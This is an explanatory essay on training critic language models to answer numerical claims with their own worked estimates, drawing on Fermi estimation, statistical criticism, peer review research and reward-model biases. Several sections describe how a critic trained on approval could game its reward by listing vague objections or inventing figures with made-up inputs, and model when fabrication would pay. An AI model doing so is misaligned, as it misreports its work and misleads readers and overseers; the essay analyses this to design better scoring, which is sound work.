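# Training language models to answer quantitative claims with competing estimates

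## What a competing estimate is

A competing estimate is a critic's own figure for a quantity that somebody else has stated, given with the steps and inputs behind it. It is one way to answer a quantitative claim, which is a statement of a number or range, such as a cost, rate, count or probability. A more familiar way is the bare objection, in which the critic names a possible flaw ("this ignores confounding") without saying how much it would change the number. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now train some of them to criticise texts and answers, and how a company scores those criticisms affects the kind of reply its models learn to write. Whether developers should train models to give competing estimates is an open question. The relevant work comes from fields such as peer review, statistics, regulation and machine learning,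 where people seldom cite work from the other fields.

### The piano tuners of Chicago

Suppose someone claims that Chicago has 1,000 piano tuners. One critic replies that most homes have no piano, which is true but is a bare objection. Another critic gives a competing estimate. Chicago has about 2.7 million people, or 1.08 million households at 2.5 people each. If 1 household in 20 has a piano, there are 54,000 pianos. If each piano needs one tuning a year and a tuner does 1,000 tunings a year, the city has work for 54 tuners.

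This calculation is a Fermi estimate, a rough figure made by multiplying a few guessed quantities and meant to be right to within about a factor of ten. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who estimated the strength of the first atomic bomb test at 10 kilotons of TNT from how far the blast carried some scraps of paper. The accepted value is now 21 kilotons. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021) turned such questions into a test for language models, with about a thousand real-world examples.

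The claim and the competing estimate differ by a factor of 18.5, or 1.27 orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Log error measures how wrong an estimate is on the same scale. It is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true value, so 1 means ten times too high and −1 means ten times too low. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) describes a Science Olympiad scoring rule that also uses orders of magnitude. An answer in the right order of magnitude earns full points, and an answer one order out loses a third of them.

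A competing estimate can be further from the truth than the claim it answers. In its May 2023 employment survey, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 350 musical instrument repairers and tuners in the Chicago metropolitan area. Against that number, the claim has a log error of 0.46 and the competing estimate has one of −0.81, so the claim is closer. But the Bureau's figure covers every kind of instrument and suburbs as far as Indiana and Wisconsin, and it omits the self-employed, so the number of piano tuners in the city proper could be well above or below 350. Wagedex's *Musical Instrument Repairers and Tuners in Chicago-Naperville-Elgin*, a page that repackages the Bureau's later data, lists 150 for May 2025. Against 150, the errors are 0.82 and −0.44, so the competing estimate is closer. The competing estimate is closer if the true number is below about 232, and the claim is closer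 if it is above.

The advantage of a competing estimate is that other people can check each step. Fresno State's *piano tuners*, a worksheet on the same question, reaches 150 by the same steps: 3 million people, families of four, 1 family in 5 with a piano, one tuning a year, and 1,000 tunings per tuner. Comparing it with the estimate of 54 shows where the two disagree. The worksheet assumes a share of piano owners four times as high, its larger families offset part of that, and the difference in population hardly matters. Because the steps are stated, two people who disagree can find out how many homes have a piano, which they wouldn't know to do if they had only asserted 54 and 150.

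The critic can also work backwards from the answer. A thousand tuners doing 1,000 tunings each would need a million pianos, and with the other inputs fixed that means a piano in about 93% of Chicago's households. This is a break-even value, the value an assumption would need in order to overturn a conclusion, in this case the critic's conclusion that 1,000 is too high. Break-even values are well established in US regulation. The White House budget office strongly recommends that agencies report them, according to *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a law review article about the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's enthusiasm for the method. A break-even value is of little use alone, since somebody has to know whether it is plausible. Sunstein suggests comparing it with a benchmark, such as the value of a statistical life (then $9 million) as a ceiling on harms that fall short of death. For pianos,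 anyone who has visited a few homes can tell that 93% is too high.

### Four kinds of reply

Between the bare objection and the full sum there are intermediate replies. In rising order of content, the critic of the 1,000 tuners could offer:

1. A bare objection: "Most homes have no piano."
2. An objection with a direction: "Most homes have no piano, so 1,000 is too high."
3. A sensitivity analysis, which is a calculation of how a result changes when an assumption behind it changes: "Each percentage point of piano ownership adds about 11 tuners, so 1,000 tuners would take 93% ownership."
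4. A full competing estimate with an interval: "About 54, and with 90% confidence between 7 and 390."

The interval in the last reply reflects uncertainty in three of the inputs, which are guesses; population and household size are well known. If each guess is typically off by a factor of two (one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale) and the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The combined error is the square root of three times 0.30, or 0.52 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 3.3. A 90% interval extends 1.645 times as far on that scale, a factor of 7.2 each way. The errors would not cancel this way if they all leaned in one direction, or if the calculation left something out. This one leaves out the pianos in schools, churches and concert halls, so 54 is probably somewhat low for that reason alone.

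How useful the replies are depends on what the reader has to decide. Suppose a reader is thinking of opening a shop for tuning supplies and needs at least 300 tuners in the city to stay in business. She learns from the bare objection which input to check, but not much else. "Most homes have no piano" is true whether 49% of households own one or 1% do, and with the other inputs fixed, those shares give 529 tuners and 11. She can at least guess whether this objection would raise or lower the estimate. With many objections she could not. For example, confounding, in which a third factor influences both a supposed cause and its effect, can push a result up or down.

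Saying that the claimed number is too high makes it an upper limit. That would settle the question if she needed 1,500 customers, but it doesn't help if she needs 300.

The sensitivity analysis lets her put in her own knowledge. Three hundred tuners would take a piano in 28% of households, and she may have a good idea whether that is credible, or know a piano dealer who has. The critic meanwhile has committed to no view on ownership at all, which makes this a comfortable reply for someone who knows how the quantity depends on its inputs and does not know the inputs. (Statisticians have formal versions, which bound how strong a hidden influence would have to be to explain a result away.)

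She can act on the full estimate. If the interval is well calibrated, the chance of 300 or more tuners is about 1 in 13, and she should probably consider another business. She can also check later how good the critic was by comparing the estimate with a proper count. The first two replies give her little way to do that, because "most homes have no piano" and "1,000 is too high" would both be correct whether the count was 20 or 500. A critic who wrote only such sentences could have an excellent record while knowing very little about pianos. Anyone who trains a critic by scoring it will face the same problem.

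### How a language model learns to criticise

A language model writes text one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from probabilities that depend on billions of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model write several replies to a prompt, scores each one, and adjusts those numbers to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. After many rounds, the model picks up whatever habits tended to score well, including ones the developer never meant to encourage.

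Training therefore depends on how replies are scored. When a question has a known numerical answer, a short program can score a reply by any of several rules. No such program exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers rely on human approval. People compare two replies and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give a reply a score that stands in for their judgement. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) reports that the developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, collected a million of these comparisons. Once trained, the reward model scores replies without anyone having to read each one.

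A critic model is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to criticise a text or an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues built an early one and measured the quality of its critiques by asking people how helpful they were. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic for computer code. They sampled several critiques of each answer, paid contractors to rate them, trained a reward model to predict the ratings, and used reinforcement learning to raise the critic's reward model score. Finally, they searched among candidate critiques for those that scored best. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

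McAleese and colleagues worried that contractors would struggle to check a free-form critique that made obscure claims. For most of the training data, they had contractors plant a bug in the code first, so that the person rating the critiques knew at least one thing a good critique had to find. Raters agreed more often when they had such a reference, and critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse. For a quantity, a known true value would serve the same purpose as a planted bug.

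### Why approval might favour objections over sums

Without such a reference, a critic trained on human approval might learn to write fluent objections instead of doing calculations. This is a hypothesis, because none of the studies below asked people whether a bare objection or a competing estimate was the better response to the same claim.

A rater can accept the objection "this ignores confounding" in a few seconds, and it is nearly always at least partly true. An estimate calculated from five inputs gives the same rater five things to check, any of which could be wrong. Objections are also easy to add. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique was more likely to catch a given bug the more claims it made, but that longer critiques also contained more nitpicks and more invented bugs. They told their contractors to mark nitpicks down. A less careful scheme would reward a long list of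 objections.

Some evidence supports this, though most of it concerns ordinary answers to questions. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers to 100 questions about language-processing research, one specific and the other a broad survey of generalities. Four reward models gave the vague answer the higher score about 61% of the time, while three expert judges, all coauthors of the paper, mostly preferred the specific one. In this case the reward models were at fault, because they had learned from human choices a preference that careful readers did not share. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that vague statements are harder to prove false and so lose fewer comparisons in the training data. Further training on just 1,000 pairs in which the vague answer lost reduced the models' disagreement with the human judges by about 23 percentage points.

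Estimates given as intervals may be rated lower because they sound less certain. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), people preferred answers in a more assertive tone, and their overall ratings gave too little weight to factual errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, and five reward models became 22.6% less accurate, on average, at ranking those answers above wrong ones. An interval is a more informative hedge than that phrase, so it is only a guess that reward models would treat it the same way. Length could also affect the scores of competing estimates, since a worked sum is longer than a one-line objection. In the same study, an older reward model scored long-winded answers too high, while several recent ones sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a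 wordy correct one.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) provides the closest evidence on critics themselves. Critics trained on preferences between critiques wrote thorough analyses, but their suggestions were often vague. Critics rewarded for the revisions that followed gave more specific advice. However, a language model supplied those preferences, so the result is weak evidence about human raters.

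There is also evidence for the opposite worry, that approval favours numbers regardless of their quality. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) used the name "concreteness bias" for the tendency of judge models (language models that grade answers) to favour answers with citations, technical terms and numerical values. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured it on 362 pairs of answers by adding such details to the worse answer and removing them from the better one. This overturned between 1.4% and 75.1% of previously correct verdicts, depending on the judge; among the reward models tested, the range was 7.8% to 38.2%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which surveys such faults, includes a preference for invented supporting details. A critic trained against a reward model with this fault could learn to write what looks like a calculation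 but uses made-up inputs.

The two worries are compatible. Bharadwaj and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both tested the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their reward models leaned towards vague answers on average, while Zhou and colleagues found that spurious detail overturned 18.3% of the Skywork model's correct verdicts. Breadth and detail can both make an answer look thorough, and neither has much to do with whether 54 is closer to the truth than 1,000.

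## Whether a critic should have to supply a number

In 1960 the biostatistician Irwin Bross published "Statistical Criticism" in the journal *Cancer*. His main rule was that critics of a study must show that their counterhypothesis, a rival explanation of the study's result, is tenable. Someone who complains that a study ignored income is in effect proposing that income produced the result. Under Bross's rule, that person has to defend this explanation and can't just leave the authors to refute it.

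The journal *Observational Studies* reprinted the article in 2018 with eight commentaries. One was by the statistician Andrew Gelman, whose *Learning from and responding to statistical criticism* lists four habits that Bross wanted critics to get beyond: hit-and-run criticism, dogmatism, speculation and tunnel vision. The claim that Chicago has 1,000 piano tuners can illustrate them. A hit-and-run critic says that most homes have no piano and adds nothing more. A dogmatic critic rejects the figure, insisting that only a census can count tuners. A speculative critic suggests, without evidence, that Chicagoans may have started tuning their own pianos. A critic with tunnel vision considers only the homes without pianos and ignores schools and concert halls.

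Bross's rule does not require a competing estimate, since an explanation can be tenable without being right or exact. But when the result is a quantity, whether an explanation is tenable depends partly on how large an effect it would produce. Suppose a study finds that gym members live six years longer than other people, and a critic answers that gym members are richer. They probably are, but if the difference in income adds only six months of life, it cannot account for the six years. A critic who never estimated the size of the effect would not know this. Bross's standard is somewhere near the sensitivity analysis in the list of four replies to the piano claim.

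It is less clear how strong the case for a rival explanation has to be. The higher the standard, the more a critic needs to know about the field. A statistician can object to a cancer study on general grounds without knowing about cancer, but to show that the objection is tenable she has to learn about tumours and how hospitals record them. Bross feared that his rule would draw statisticians into the details of other people's subjects, although his own work went deep into them. This is a smaller concern for language models, which are trained on some text about most subjects.

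### The value of weak criticism

Gelman thinks Bross asks for too much. He sorts criticism into five kinds, roughly from best to worst: a thorough reassessment, a narrow but precise correction, the identification of a potential problem, confusion, and the hack job. He argues that nearly all criticism has value. Even blinkered criticism has sometimes shown him important flaws in his published work, which he could then fix.

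Gelman also points out that once a paper is published, people expect a critic to show that a flaw matters. In peer review, a reviewer may raise a possible flaw without showing that it has consequences, and the author then has to fix it or show that it doesn't matter. He is not sure that either burden is appropriate, and would prefer journals to publish the reviewers' reports and append later criticism to the article. He thinks bad criticism should be answered with more criticism, and while he concedes that hacks and trolls can exploit an open system, he calls that mainly an economic and political problem.

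His argument is persuasive for authors like him, who know the work well enough to find the useful point in a confused remark and have a reason to try. Other readers are in a worse position to do this, and they have too many criticisms to sort through. Gwern, in *How Should We Critique Research?*, observes that any study falls short of an ideal in so many ways that the possible criticisms become meaningless, and proposes that a good criticism is one likely to change what people ultimately do. For the reader whose shop needs 300 tuners, an objection matters if it would lower the claim from 1,000 to 54, but not if it would only lower it to 900. A language model adds to the volume because it can write a hundred bare objections to any claim in a minute or two, and somebody has to read them.

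An objection without a number is much more useful when the people who hear it can look into it. Small (2024), in *Protocols for Observational Studies*, describes planning a study of whether playing American football in high school harms people's minds later in life. He and his collaborators matched men who had played with similar men who had not, and planned to compare their depression and cognition at 65. They then checked the matched groups together for problems. One collaborator worried about a genetic variant that raises the risk of dementia, which the matching had left out. The team had the genetic data and found the variant balanced between the groups. Another said, "Depressed poets don't play football." If boys who choose sport are less prone to depression anyway, a comparison with other boys could hide harm that football does. So the team set up several control groups that differed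 in how interested the boys had been in sport.

Neither collaborator offered a number, and one would probably have added little. The people who heard the first objection could settle it from data they already had, and the second came while they could still change the design. But Small is stricter about such objections once a study is finished. He writes that a claim about hidden bias is not credible merely because nobody observed the factor involved, and he wants a sensitivity analysis to test it.

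What a critic should supply depends partly on who will use the criticism. A model that comments on a draft for its author is in the position of Small's collaborators, and a quick remark may be all the author needs. But when it comments on a published number for a reader, it is in the position of Bross's critic. The reader cannot redo the study, so if the critic doesn't say how much an objection matters, probably nobody will.

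### What a critic gains by committing to a figure

Working out a number can stop a critic from making a pointless objection. Someone might object to the estimate of 54 tuners because the census misses some residents. If it misses 5% of them, the correction adds fewer than three tuners, and a critic who calculates this first will probably drop the objection.

Estimates also make it clear who disagrees with whom. Two critics may both say that 1,000 tuners is too high, one because she believes the number is 900 and the other because he believes it is 54. Without these estimates the critics would seem to agree, even though she is much closer to the claimant than to him. An argument between the two critics would be more informative than either one's argument with the claimant.

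A specific number also gives the claimant something to test. Rosenbaum (2015), in *Some Counterclaims Undermine Themselves in Observational Studies*, examines the counterclaim that a treatment has no effect and that the whole association comes from who received it. His example is seat belts. He uses US records of fatal crashes to compare injuries within pairs of people, such as a belted driver and an unbelted passenger. A critic can always reply that belts are useless and that the people who wear them differ in some other way.

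Rosenbaum assumes that the critic is right and belts do nothing. Then they don't keep people from being thrown out of the car either. Normally it would be a mistake to select the pairs in which exactly one person was ejected, because belts may affect ejection, and selecting cases by a consequence of the treatment can distort the comparison. But if belts have no effect on ejection, the claimant can legitimately select those pairs, and the evidence from them may withstand a far larger hidden bias than the original evidence could. In that case the counterclaim has strengthened the claim it was meant to defeat. The logic resembles a proof by contradiction, which assumes a statement in order to show that it is false.

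"Belts do nothing" is a competing estimate of zero, and this test depends on the estimate being zero. It would not work against a critic who said that belts do half as much good as the study found, because belts might then affect ejection as well, and it certainly would not work against one who said only that there may be some bias. That last criticism is the hardest to refute, which is a reason to give it little credit.

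### When the critic has no data

The main argument against requiring a number is that it silences people who have found a real error but cannot say how large it is. Showing that a rival explanation is tenable takes data, and sometimes the data are private or nobody ever collected them. The requirement also makes criticism more work. A critic may notice in five minutes that a study left something out but need months to reanalyse it, and few people will do months of unpaid work to correct a stranger. The extra work is a weaker objection for language models, which calculate quickly, but missing data limit them as much as they limit people.

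A critic without data can still say how large the error would have to be. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a method that needs only the published estimate and its confidence interval, the range of values that are reasonably plausible given the study's data. The reader takes the end of the interval nearest to "no effect". Unmeasured differences between the groups would have to be at least that large, in the right direction, for the interval to include no effect.

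One of their examples is a 1987 study which found that women who consumed a moderate amount of caffeine during pregnancy, about two to three cups of coffee a day, were 2.3 times as likely to have a baby of low birth weight, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 5.2. Because the lower end is 1.1, the study would no longer show with confidence that caffeine does harm if the coffee drinkers were 10% more likely to have small babies for some other reason. (Bringing the best estimate down to no effect would take a factor of 2.3.) The study controlled for smoking, alcohol and marijuana but not, for example, cocaine. A critic who says that cocaine use could easily make a 10% difference has said much more than that the study left it out, and hasn't needed to look up any facts about cocaine. In a later randomised trial on a closely related question, pregnant women who switched to decaffeinated coffee had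 babies no heavier than those of women who carried on as usual.

The same method can make a false claim look safe. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and the chemist Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took large doses of vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. Those on vitamin C lived about 160 days longer on average, with an interval from about 100 to 220 days. To explain even the low end, something other than vitamin C would have had to add about 100 days of life, which seems like a lot for dying patients. William DeWys of the National Cancer Institute objected that the groups were not comparable, because the comparison had left out the stage of the disease and where it had spread. He found evidence that the vitamin C patients had been labelled terminal much earlier in their illness, which would make them seem to survive longer whatever they took. Several randomised trials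 then found that vitamin C had no effect on survival.

DeWys found evidence for the possible flaw he named, but his objection was good because it identified the right omission. Requiring him to say how many of the 160 days came from the earlier start before he could object would have delayed the most important criticism of the study, while a critic who only calculated the 100 days might have been reassured. Zhang and Small conclude that a large effect means little if the study failed to adjust for the obvious factors. An objection can also fail because the factor it names is real but too weak. In the dispute over smoking, the statistician R. A. Fisher proposed a genetic cause of both smoking and lung cancer, which turned out to exist but was much too weak to explain the link between them.

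### Experiments with counterplans

Management researchers have run experiments on a similar question, whether a critic should have to offer an alternative, by comparing two ways of organising disagreement in decision-making groups. In devil's advocacy, some members attack the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, they must also put forward a counterplan, usually one that starts from opposite assumptions. The counterplan is like a critic's competing estimate.

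The results do not favour either method consistently. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared both with consensus, in which the group talks until it agrees, and found that both did better. Groups using dialectical inquiry also brought better assumptions to light than groups using devil's advocacy. Stone and colleagues found the reverse in an experiment with 25 groups. That is about a dozen groups per method at most, so a few unusually good or bad ones could account for the disagreement. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which pooled such experiments, found neither method better than the other.

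The experiments used business plans, so their evidence applies only loosely to estimates. A plan has no true value to compare a counterplan with, so the experiments did not involve the main advantage of a competing estimate, which is that somebody can check it later. The people who wrote counterplans were also arguing a position because the procedure required it, whereas a critic who estimates 54 tuners should actually believe that 54 is about right. If anything, the experiments are evidence against the idea that having to propose an alternative makes people think better about the original. The case for numbers therefore rests on what readers and scorers can do with them.

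By 1980 Bross had come to advocate "adversary science", a quasi-judicial proceeding for settling controversial questions of public policy, and he took part in a pilot at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The pilot showed that setting up two sides in such a proceeding may inflame a political conflict instead of calming it. A training scheme that rewards a critic for being far from the original claim could have a similar effect, since the critic would learn to disagree whether or not the claim was wrong.

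### Objections that need no number

Some objections are complete without any estimate, and a rule that ignored them would throw away good criticism:

- **An undefined quantity.** "Piano tuners in Chicago" might or might not include suburban tuners, or a music teacher who tunes a few pianos at weekends. Until the claimant decides, there is no true value for a competing estimate to be close to.
- **A logical error.** Suppose the claimant reasons that every tuner owns a tuning fork and that 1,000 Chicagoans own one, so there are 1,000 tuners. The premises show only that there are at most 1,000.
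- **A circular source.** The claimant cites a directory, and the directory copied its figure from the claimant.
- **A wrong unit.** A claimant who divides the city's yearly tunings by the number a tuner does in a month gets a result twelve times too high.
- **A changed target.** Small gives the example of a study that claimed hydroxychloroquine worked against COVID-19. The researchers had registered a plan to test for the virus on days 1, 4, 7 and 14 after treatment. Their paper made day 6 the main outcome and gave results for days 3 to 6. Day 4 was the only planned day among them, and the evidence for the drug was weakest on that day.

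The wrong unit is a special case because correcting it takes a single division, so the critic might as well do it. The logical error gives an upper limit. Pointing out the circular source or the changed target removes a reason to believe the claim but leaves the critic with no idea what the right number is. A critic doesn't need to estimate hydroxychloroquine's effect to see that choosing the day retrospectively weakens the evidence.

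After such an objection, the reader is left with whatever she believed before she heard the claim. That may be enough if she can wait for a better study. If she has to decide this week whether to open the shop, she still needs an estimate, and a critic who can give a rough one should do so, even though the objection is valid without it.

### A duty, a default or a bonus

A developer could ask a critic for a number in at least three ways. The developer could require one and give no credit to an objection without it. A number could be the default, so that a critic who can't give one explains why and loses little or no credit if the explanation is good. Or the number could be a bonus, with full credit for any sound objection and extra for an estimate.

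The choice affects the incentive to invent figures. Suppose a critique with a well-founded estimate scores 1, and a sound objection without a number scores *d*. The scorer catches a fraction *p* of invented figures and gives each of those a score of −*c*. The rest pass as well founded and score 1. An invented figure then scores (1 − *p*) − *pc* on average. A critic that has no data and cares only about its score will invent a figure whenever this average is more than *d*, which happens when *p* is less than (1 − *d*)/(1 + *c*). The table gives the share of invented figures that the scorer would have to catch for an honest objection without a number to score at least as well as an invented figure.

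| Score for an honest objection without a number | A caught invention scores 0 | A caught invention scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a duty) | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10% |

If critics were required to supply an estimate and faced no penalty for inventing one, the scorer would have to catch every invention. Suppose instead that an objection earns 1 and an objection with an estimate earns 1.25. After rescaling, this is the same as the bottom row, and a scorer that catches one invention in five is good enough even without a penalty. Penalties also help, but a scorer that cannot tell an invented figure from an honest estimate that turned out to be wrong will punish both, and a critic trained that way may learn to withhold its estimates.

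If objections without numbers score highly, Bross's original complaint applies again. At 0.8 points each, a critic would earn 8 points for listing ten of them and only 1 for a careful calculation. The nitpicks that McAleese and colleagues found in longer critiques of code were a mild case of this. Scoring the critique as a whole, instead of each objection, would remove most of the incentive to list so many, but the scorer would still have to decide whether the objections were any good.

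A default would be the best of the three if the scorer could judge excuses. It would allow DeWys's objection and everything in the list above, but would still require a calculation from a critic who says that most homes have no piano, because anyone can guess a rate of ownership. But "the available data do not permit an estimate" is as easy to write as "this ignores confounding" and nearly as hard to refute, so a model under a default might learn to write that sentence. Requiring a break-even value with the excuse could make it harder to use, since a critic who has no data on piano ownership can still calculate one. A bonus avoids the problem because the critic needs no excuse, so it is probably the safer choice for a scorer that reads critiques quickly or knows little about their subject.

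## What scientific peer review asks of critics

Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference usually sends it to a few researchers in the same field. These referees write reports, and the editors then accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes. A referee who doubts a number normally explains the doubt and asks for another analysis. The author, who has the data and wants the paper published, does that analysis, so the referee never has to offer a competing estimate.

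*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., 2026) reprints the instructions that *Nature Communications* gives its referees. The journal asks them to assess whether the data are sound and the statistical tests valid, describe in detail any flaw serious enough to prevent publication, and suggest further experiments or data that the authors could reasonably supply in a revision. The editors occasionally ask a referee to check the authors' code as well. The journal doesn't ask referees for their own estimates.

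Authors, by contrast, are supposed to work out how much their study's flaws matter. STROBE is a 22-item checklist for reporting observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without assigning them a treatment. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* (Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues, 2007) explains each item with a published example. Authors describe any sensitivity analyses under item 12e and discuss the direction and magnitude of any potential bias under item 19. An author who did all of this would have given a numerical estimate of the bias from confounding before any referee could object that the study ignored it.

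The example for item 12e comes from a study of contraceptive pills and fatal heart attacks. The researchers lacked data on 38 of the 148 women who had died but on only 15 of the 437 who were alive, which could have distorted the comparison. They assumed that the women with missing data had taken the pill as often as the others, and recalculated for two extreme cases, one in which all the pill users among them took second-generation pills and one in which they all took third-generation pills. A referee could probably have done this too, since it takes little more than the counts in the study's tables, but other calculations need patient records that only the researchers have.

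In practice, authors often don't give a magnitude. Vandenbroucke and colleagues illustrate item 19 with a telephone survey about weight-loss counselling, whose authors say twice that they may have overestimated how common counselling is but never say by how much. Their objection gives only a direction, like the second of the four replies to the piano claim. Vandenbroucke and colleagues also mention a survey in which *Lancet* authors admitted to important weaknesses that they had left out of their published articles. STROBE covers only reporting, so an author who did no sensitivity analysis has nothing to describe under item 12e.

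### After publication

Once a paper is published, the burden of proof shifts to the critic, as Gelman observed, and the critic can no longer make the author do anything. Critics who publish a reanalysis have therefore done the calculation themselves. A published reply can also include a calculation that uses no new data. Vandenbroucke and colleagues recall how Jerome Cornfield and others responded in 1959 to the suggestion that a hidden factor explained the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get the disease. To produce that ratio by itself, the factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody could think of such a factor.

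In that dispute, the defenders of the claim did the calculation. Fisher could have done it too and found out how strong his proposed gene needed to be. A published comment can also succeed without a calculation, as DeWys's did in the case of vitamin C.

### What referees write

Nobody seems to have measured how often referees do their own calculations. Several studies have sorted referees' comments by type, and these at least show how often referees ask someone else to do a calculation.

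Fichtl and colleagues collected reviews of 50 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. They had a language model split each review into separate points and label them. Human reviewers recommended an action for 69% of the weaknesses they raised. Of those recommendations, 40% were requests for clarification, 21% for a new experiment, 16% for rewriting and 15% for a new analysis. So about a quarter of all the weaknesses came with a request for a new experiment or analysis.

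Their scheme has no label for a reviewer's own calculation. Suppose a referee wrote that if 5% of homes have pianos, Chicago has work for 54 tuners. The labelling model would record a weakness with no recommendation, as it would for "most homes have no piano". Even a very large study using this scheme could not measure how often referees calculate.

*Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (Stephen, 2022) hand-sorted reviewers' comments on 40 papers in psychology, public health and research on publishing. Its methods category combined criticisms of the method, suggestions for new or revised analyses, and requests for more information, so it doesn't separate reviewers' own calculations from requests for them. The paper also describes earlier work on quantitative sociology papers, in which the theoretical framing changed most during review and the data analysis changed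 far less, so referees in that field may not ask for many new numbers.

Editors and referees at medical journals sometimes ask for additional analyses. For *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018) wrote to authors from 893 randomised trials in 18 leading medical journals, and 258 replied. Of these, 94 (36%) said that editors or referees had asked them for additional analyses, and 83 complied. Avoiding rejection was a main motive for 49 authors, while 30 wanted to improve the statistics. Seventy-two of the 94 said the published article did not disclose that the analysis was missing from the trial's original plan.

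Hopewell and colleagues would like to discourage such unplanned analyses, because each one is another chance to find a pattern that is only luck. The survey covers only published trials, whose authors rated the quality of review at 8.5 out of 10 on average. Authors who spent a month on extra analyses and still weren't published might have rated it lower.

### How many errors referees find

To test referees, a medical journal recruited 607 of them and sent them three trial reports, each with nine major errors added, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that referees found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine errors, depending on the report. Nearly a quarter found one error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

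If three referees each found a random third of the errors, together they would find about 70%. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are harder to see and referees tend to miss the same ones. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at a machine-learning conference in which only 1 of 79 human reviews caught a planted flaw.

In one recent test, language models also missed most planted errors. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) presents a reviewing system that identified 27% of the logical errors planted in a set of papers, compared with 21% for the best competing system. The medical referees reviewed different papers with different errors, so these results don't show whether the system is better or worse than they were.

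In each experiment, the experimenters scored referees by the number of errors they found and gave no extra credit for working out how an error affected the trial's result. They could have asked referees to do this, since they had the original papers and knew the correct figures.

If any referees do their own calculations, they are probably the specialist statisticians whom some journals employ. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial in which manuscripts got an additional statistical referee, referees with a reporting checklist, both or neither. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools two trials of statistical referees, covering 105 manuscripts. Adding a statistician raised the quality of the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.19 to 0.98).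 That is a moderate improvement, but a manuscript can score well on quality by explaining its methods clearly, even if nobody has checked the calculations.

In Hopewell and colleagues' survey, 69 authors had to change or clarify the analysis of their trial's main outcome, and in 46% of those cases a statistician was among the people who asked. *Does peer review improve the statistical content of manuscripts?* covers 27,467 submissions to four journals and counts the different statistical terms in each manuscript before and after review. Of the manuscripts that survived the first round, nearly half gained terms, about a quarter lost some and the rest stayed the same. These counts give only a rough idea of how authors respond to statistical requests, because a manuscript can gain terms without getting any closer to the right answer.

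### How people and models grade reviews

Researchers now grade reviews with rubrics, both to monitor conferences and to train and compare models that write reviews. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) used three criteria: substantiveness (how much information a review contains), actionability (whether it suggests concrete steps to improve the paper) and grounding (whether it ties its judgements to the paper or to earlier work). They found no consistent decline in the median quality of reviews at AI conferences.

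They measured actionability by having a language model score each comment and a simpler program count the sentences in which the reviewer asked for something. Under the second measure, a review scores higher every time the reviewer adds a request. Kuznetsov and colleagues themselves paraphrase a Reddit user who complained of working for a week on pointless experiments to keep reviewers happy.

Fang and colleagues graded reviews on actionability, grounding, technical depth and verifiability (whether the reviewer explains why a criticism is justified). Fichtl and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade reviews on understanding, coverage, evidence support, constructiveness and conciseness. None of the three rubrics mentions a reviewer's own calculation. The table applies the most relevant criteria to a reviewer who answers a claim of 1,000 piano tuners with an estimate of 54.

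| Criterion | What earns a high score | Credit for the estimate of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Request count (Kuznetsov and colleagues) | Sentences that ask the authors to do something | None |
| Actionability (Kuznetsov and colleagues; Fang and colleagues) | Steps that the authors could take | Little, unless the reviewer adds a suggestion |
| Grounding (Kuznetsov and colleagues; Fang and colleagues) | Comments tied to particular parts of the paper | Some, for identifying the disputed number |
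| Verifiability (Fang and colleagues) | Reasons for the criticism | Probably a good deal, since the steps are the reasons |
| Constructiveness (Fichtl and colleagues) | Criticisms that come with a way to fix them | Little, unless the reviewer adds a suggestion |
| Evidence support (Fichtl and colleagues) | Correct, well-supported points, and extra information such as counterexamples | Probably a good deal |

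A calculation can count towards verifiability and evidence support, but a reviewer can also do well on both by quoting the paper carefully. Evidence scores may also already be too high for a calculation to improve them. GPT-5 gave every one of its own reviews of ICLR papers 5 out of 5 for evidence support, so adding a calculation could not have raised their scores. Human reviews averaged 2.5.

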